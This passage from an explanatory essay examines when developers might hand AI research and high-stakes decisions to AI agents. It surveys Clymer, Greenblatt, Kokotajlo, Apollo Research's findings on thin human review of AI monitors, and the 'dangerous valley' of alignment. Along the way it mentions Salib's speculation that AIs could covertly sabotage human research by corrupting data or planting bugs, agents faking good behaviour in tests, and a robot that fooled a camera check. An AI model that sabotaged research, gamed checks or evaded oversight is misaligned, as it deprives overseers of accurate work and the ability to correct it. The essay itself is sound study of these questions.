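75w + 15(1 − w) = 15 + 60w,

which is more than 45 only if w is above 50%. If each AI doubts the other, both build. Each developer then expects 45 instead of 75, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one successor is flawed. Neither AI has misjudged its own successor or wanted anything bad for its operator.

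Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Salib suggests that AI development may have this structure. If so, an agreement to wait would be easier to keep than in a classic arms race, where each side gains by breaking the agreement even if the other keeps it. The two developers would still need a reason to trust each other, though a developer with a long enough lead could wait without that trust.

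Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do. They could show each other their code, and an AI could predict how an exact copy of itself would behave. Very few AIs would be capable of improving themselves at first, so fewer parties would have to agree. But an AI may be unable to understand the code it is shown, and people could keep building new AIs until there were too many to coordinate. Salib speculates that AIs might then sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs. An aligned AI would not do this secretly. It could warn its operator or refuse to help, but she could still give the job to a less cautious AI.

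## When should people let an AI take on such a task?

An aligned AI can warn its operator that a task is dangerous, but she still has to decide who should do it. Keeping the task from the AI doesn't make anyone safer if she then does it herself worse than the AI would.

### Safer than the people it replaces

The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposed in 2025 that developers entrust a task to AI agents when the agents are likely to do it more safely than the people who would otherwise do it. This test doesn't require developers to assess whether the agents are safe in an absolute sense, which he thinks would be very hard.

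Keeping people in charge is not automatically safer. Human researchers can leak secrets, corrupt training data or make mistakes, and their control may be only a formality. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while people press "approve". Spending just one minute on each task would take 21 people a full working day. In his view, a developer has already reached what researchers call a handoff once AI agents do most of its research and human oversight makes little difference to safety.

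Clymer sets two conditions for a handoff that improves safety. The AI agents must be more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters to the task, including foreseeing the effects of their actions and suspecting where they might be wrong. They must also be about as safe as they appear to be, and stay that way until they finish.

Developers could test the first condition much as employers test applicants, with interviews and trial work. A new AI has no long career to examine, so Clymer suggests removing the safety research of 2024 and 2025 from its training data and asking it to make progress without it. If the AI rediscovered many of the results much faster than people first found them, that would be some evidence that it can do long projects. A founder could adapt this test by giving an AI the facts that Beryl Buck's lawyer had in 1973 and seeing whether it asks what should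 happen to the Marin restriction if the shares soar. This would work only on an AI that had never read about the case.

Clymer expects the second condition to be harder to verify. He argues that if agents behave safely in tests that resemble the real task, and aren't faking, it would be odd for their behaviour to change when the task begins. One critic objected that a kind, well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy might do terrible damage without ever having faked his kindness, because running an economy takes skills that he never needed as a musician. Clymer replied that developers would have to show separately that the agents have the necessary skills. That is a fair answer, but it means that developers can learn little from an AI's good character about how safely it would handle a new kind of task.

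The comparison also leaves out the option of not doing the task at all. If a developer's staff would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster and its AI a 15% chance, the AI is the better choice, but it would be better still for neither to start. Developers who face a reckless rival may not have that option, but someone founding an organisation can nearly always avoid the dangerous task by leaving the charter open to amendment.

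### One handoff, many, or advice first

Clymer describes three forms of handoff. In a one-time handoff, an AI does all the remaining work of creating a safe superintelligence. In an iterated handoff, it builds a more capable successor and passes the rest of the work on. In the third form, the AI advises the developer on whether to trust it with either of these jobs. Clymer compares the developer to a chief executive with an important project, who can hire an experienced manager, hire a recruiter to find one, or consult a credible friend who thinks he himself would suit the job.

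A one-time handoff needs the most evidence in advance. The tests should resemble the whole job, which may equal years of human work, so they would be slow and expensive. Drafting a permanent charter is also a one-time handoff, because nobody can revise it after seeing how it turns out.

An iterated handoff can begin with less evidence. The developer needs evidence that the first AI will do the first step safely, and that it will keep testing itself and its successors at least as well as people would, even as the tasks get harder. She also needs evidence that the agents won't all fail together. If they are copies of one another, a single persuasive idea could change every agent's values. A person who was still involved might have noticed the idea spreading.

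Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. After a small nudge, the ball rolls back to the centre, much as agents might find and repair a small fault in a successor. A large nudge knocks it out of the bowl. He doesn't know whether real AIs work like this, and whether a chain of successors improves or deteriorates depends on whether errors shrink from one generation to the next. An organisation whose mission lapses unless people renew it gets some of the benefit of small steps, because people can review the mission before each renewal.

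An adviser has to be honest and judge its own abilities well. Clymer suggests letting AI agents do the equivalent of several years of research on whether to hand over, while people check a sample of the records. A reviewer might ask whether the agents had considered a certain objection or run a certain experiment, and the agents would show her where. If they had dealt with everything she could think of, further human work would probably not change the answer. But she may not know which questions to ask, and an adviser that honestly overrates its abilities will recommend itself for the task. Clymer would therefore combine the three forms.

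Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI whose arguments deserve their trust. Yudkowsky imagined a foundation that holds essay contests to find its mistakes, but whose judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them. Clymer replied that developers could train an AI to imitate how reasonable people change their minds as evidence comes in, and then let it think for much longer than they could. This would avoid copying the judges' present opinions, but somebody would still have to decide which changes of mind are reasonable, and the foundation's judges would be bad at that too.

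### Wisdom as well as good motives

Ryan Greenblatt gives a fuller account of what the AI would need in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He mostly sets scheming aside, as Clymer's critic did with the musician, and considers AIs that do virtually all the work of building their successors, make the strategic decisions and handle outside dangers such as rival AI projects.

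Much of this work is very hard to check. For example, the AIs would have to decide how to divide their effort between making the next system safer and making it more capable, and no test could show whether they had chosen well. Greenblatt therefore wants them to be wise, meaning that they reason well even when they get little or no feedback. They must also actually try to do what people want on such tasks, using their full abilities. An AI might be diligent at programming, where it learned from clear results, but write essays on strategy that merely look plausible.

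As a rough target, Greenblatt suggests judgement as good as that of the best human experts in safety research, which the AIs would have to maintain through the equivalent of decades of work. Those experts disagree sharply, but he doesn't think this matters very much, because he expects poorer judgement within the range of thoughtful experts to slow the work, perhaps by a factor of five, without ruining it. That is plausible for research, where later evidence can correct mistakes, but much less plausible for a charter that nobody can amend.

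Developers could test such AIs with a long trial. If the real job would take five months at 50 times human speed, or about 21 years of human work, a one-month trial would cover about four years of such work. The AIs could finish the trial quickly, but people might need years to judge the result. Redwood Research therefore suggests trials in fields that people already know well, such as string theory, with the known results kept out of the training data. Researchers could also use unpublished work. Greenblatt expects good testing to be difficult, and "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it.

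People needn't hand over everything at once. If the AIs were ready in every respect except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until later AIs were good enough. Greenblatt also wants people to keep control of long-run questions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. By that standard, an AI could help draft an organisation's charter, but people should choose any purpose that binds later generations.

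### The basin of good deference

Greenblatt hopes that the first AIs would not have to be perfect, because AIs that were aligned, wise and competent enough would build successors that were better in all three respects, and those would do the same. He calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". It extends an older idea that a sufficiently corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible. Greenblatt adds wisdom and competence because an AI that eagerly accepted correction could still make a catastrophic strategic mistake before anyone corrected it.

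He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easily AIs could enter it. He thinks the more plausible worry is that it exists but is very hard to reach. If the basin didn't exist, people might still hand over other tasks, but not the task of making later handoffs go well. They would need a different plan, such as pausing for decades while human researchers worked on alignment.

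Staying in the basin takes extra effort, which Redwood Research describes as a tax on progress. Suppose a developer needs two months of work to make its AI more capable. If keeping the new AI trustworthy adds half as much work again, the job takes three months, and the developer needs a one-month lead to keep up with a rival that skips the extra work. If it adds ten times as much work, the job takes 22 months and the developer needs a 20-month lead. The AIs might reduce the lead they need by negotiating with rivals or sharing better safety methods with them. Greenblatt expects the tax to become small eventually, but he can't say how large it would be before then.

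If the first handoff goes well, Greenblatt puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead at "pretty high", adding ">90%?" in brackets. He gives no calculation for this figure. If the first handoff had a 60% chance of going well, the chance of success by this route would be about 54%. He says that a hurried handoff would carry huge risks and that it would be much better to buy more time first.

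### The least capable AI that can do the job

Greenblatt recommends handing over important work to an AI only slightly above the minimum level the work requires, rather than waiting for the most capable AI possible. People can oversee a less capable AI more easily, so they have a better chance of training it to pursue their interests on hard tasks. It is also less likely to be scheming. If it has good judgement, it can decide later whether to trust a more capable successor, and can study the question for much longer than people could.

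The cleverer AI would save less time than its speed suggests. Suppose people need three months to prepare a safe handoff, and the AI then has to do work that would take a person 20 months. At 20 times human speed it would finish in one month, and at 500 times in about a day. The faster AI would shorten the whole project only from four months to a little over three, and people would lose that advantage if they needed an extra month to check the faster AI.

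However, it may be hard to tell when an AI has reached the minimum level. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do all the engineering in a research project but judged their own results badly, so an AI may look ready some time before it is. Greenblatt wants developers to work specifically on judgement and conceptual research, so that an AI of modest overall ability becomes good enough sooner.

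If the job requires an AI to learn from very little data, as a top expert does, that AI might quickly become superhuman, because it could also train on far more data than anyone could study in a lifetime. The least capable AI that could do the job would then already be extremely powerful. Greenblatt guesses that the job doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

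In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project distinguishes two risks that people may take when they rely on AIs. People hand over trust when they put AIs in a position where the AIs could choose to do them serious harm. They hand over decisions when AIs make the choices in practice, even if a person still has the final say. Kokotajlo compares this second kind of handoff to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

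An operator can have good reason to trust an aligned AI not to betray her and still be wrong to let it choose a permanent mission. Similarly, a charity's board might rightly trust a candidate for chief executive never to lie to it or plot against it, and still not appoint her because she takes bigger risks than the board would like. In a comment on the post, Greenblatt says that fully handing decisions over to AIs requires them to be wise even on work nobody can check, to really try to do what people want on such work, and not to seek power for themselves. He suspects that the first two requirements may be the bigger obstacles in practice.

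It can be hard to tell whether someone has handed over a decision. Another commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* imagines a president who makes every decision himself but relies on an AI for all his briefings. An operator who approves a 200-page charter after reading her AI's two-page summary is in much the same position. A third commenter finds the idea of handing over trust too vague. A company's employees could also destroy it if they all agreed to, this commenter argues, yet nobody would say the shareholders had given up control. Kokotajlo accepts that both kinds of handoff come in degrees.

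He expects, though he isn't sure, that powerful people will hand over trust too early, while the AIs may still be dangerous, and will hand over decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. He also thinks people might reasonably hand over trust when the alternatives are worse, for instance to escape an arms race or to have AIs enforce a treaty that neither side trusts the other to keep.

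### Should AIs decide what is good?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further, arguing that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much quicker than people. These AIs would think about morality and change their values when they found good reasons to, rather than simply preserve the values people have now.

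The argument starts from the claim that a lot could depend on unsettled moral questions. On one view, a future is better the more total wellbeing it contains. On another, an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some fixed level. The best possible future on the first view might contain enormous numbers of people whose lives were barely worth living, and on the second view that future could be worse than one with no people at all. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people will settle such questions, or will act on the answers if they do.

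Before a handoff, the author would look for strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming and that they were better at philosophy than the best people. The AIs' preferences should be stable but open to argument, and they should not want to lock in the values they happen to hold. They should also be intelligent enough to make the decisions they would be given, and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. For a time, people would still make the largest decisions, mostly in consultation with the AIs.

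The hardest of these to establish is that the AIs reason well about morality. The author suggests asking professional philosophers, but they, like any other judges, could approve of a persuasive mistake. There is also some tension with alignment, because an AI that acted on moral conclusions its operator rejected would not be doing what she wants, unless she wanted it to do whatever is right.

These conditions also count against letting such an AI found an organisation with a fixed purpose. An AI that expected to improve its moral views would have little reason to make its current ones permanent. Bentham's Bulldog allows an exception if the AI has strong reason to think it has found the correct values, but an AI that was wrong about morality might also misjudge how strong its reasons are.

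### Could people take the task back?

A handoff need not be permanent. AIs that took charge during an emergency might return decisions to people once it had passed, or once they reached questions of value that people ought to decide for themselves. They might also slow AI development, because they would see the same dangers people do and might be better at negotiating an agreement to avoid them. Meanwhile, they could deal with immediate risks and postpone projects such as settling space until they understood human values better.

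People can take decisions back from an AI only if they are still able to make them. This is a reason not to dismantle human institutions after a handoff, but keeping them may not be enough. Reviewing an AI's plans gives a person practice in judging someone else's work, but not in making a plan and carrying it out under pressure. Her reviews may go on sounding competent long after she has lost that ability. The better the AIs do, the more practising these skills will look like a waste of time. Having people regularly do part of the work unaided would help, though the work would be slower and more expensive.

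Dismissing the AI would not recall a successor that had already spread or make a permanent charter changeable. So being able to dismiss an AI is a good reason to let it do research, write drafts and run trials, but not to let it take the final step that nobody can reverse.

### What AI companies have promised

AI companies are already handing over much of the work of building AI to AI agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe how far this had gone by November 2026. They define handoff as the continuing delegation of all AI research and development to a company's own AI agents. Handoff is complete when agents develop their successors without humans directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising any of the work.

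They divide the process into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. AI has taken on more of the first part than of the other two. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

AIs do most of the reviewing too. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week as possibly harmful, and people look at about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from this that people review at most one transcript in a million. The estimate covers Anthropic's most-used internal platform and counts only dedicated safety reviews, so it leaves out engineers who read their own agents' code. Even when people do review an AI's advice, they may simply accept it. In one trial the researchers cite, people chose an option 86% of the time when their AI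 agent was secretly promoting it.

Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned agents, but their evidence also matters for aligned ones, because a reviewer who approves everything will approve honest mistakes too.

People have kept the most control over decisions. They still set the general direction of research, and senior staff still decide whether to go ahead with the most consequential steps. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, it is unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to leave to people no matter how capable the agents become. Anthropic has said that it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones. OpenAI has written that it does not yet know how to safely reach aligned AI that fully improves itself.

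The companies have a growing incentive to remove the steps that people still do. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. As AIs speed up everything else, each step that people keep takes up a larger share of the total time. The companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

Pistillo and colleagues want an American government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a standard for what companies must disclose. They suggest that companies report:

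- how many deliberately planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and how long people take to deal with a flagged problem;
- how far AIs lead each line of research, and how much computing power they can use for experiments without asking;
- which decisions only people may make, and any case in which an AI made one anyway;
- how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals for those decisions.

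Outside assessors would check the reports. American airport security officials already plant flaws to test their staff, projecting pictures of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether anyone notices. An operator could test herself similarly by having a colleague hide a bad clause in her AI's draft charter. If she missed it, her approval would offer little protection against clauses the AI got wrong by accident.

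Such a standard would show governments how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they should have done so. Governments would need other powers to stop a company that was going too fast. The researchers mention proposed American laws that would allow emergency orders.

### When better alignment invites more risk

As an AI becomes better aligned, its developer has less reason to hold it back. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that this can leave society worse off. They use "alignment" to mean how closely an AI acts as its developer intended, so it covers competence as well as motives.

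The problem arises because a developer receives much of the benefit of using its AI but bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose that using an AI is worth 10 units to its developer and 20 to society as a whole, including the developer. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 100 units and society 2,000.

| Risk of catastrophe | Average result for the developer | Average result for society if the developer uses the AI | Does the developer use it? |
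|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | −380 | No |
| 5% | +5 | −80 | Yes |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | +10 | Yes |

At a risk of 20%, the developer does not use the AI and nobody is hurt. If safety work reduces the risk to 5%, the AI becomes worth using for the developer, but society loses 80 units on average. Society gains only if the risk falls below 1%. Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for the range where the developer uses the AI but society loses on average, which here runs from 1% to 10%.

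The developer in this example knows the risk exactly. In practice, alignment work can give people a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People may also see methods work well on present systems and conclude that future systems will be safe, although the same methods may fail on more capable AIs.

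Guest and colleagues still think that alignment work is very valuable on the whole, and that society can manage these problems. A regulator could license risky uses of AI. Companies could agree in advance to share very large profits, which would bring their interests closer to everyone else's. Developers could also keep the ability to withdraw or restrict an AI after releasing it.

An AI's good motives alone could lead its operator into the valley. Once she was convinced that the AI would never betray her, she might give it a task she would otherwise have kept for herself, even though it was no better than before at foreseeing what could go wrong. The temptation may be greatest for someone founding a permanent organisation, because she would have the satisfaction of founding it, while most of the harm from a badly chosen mission would fall on people not yet born.
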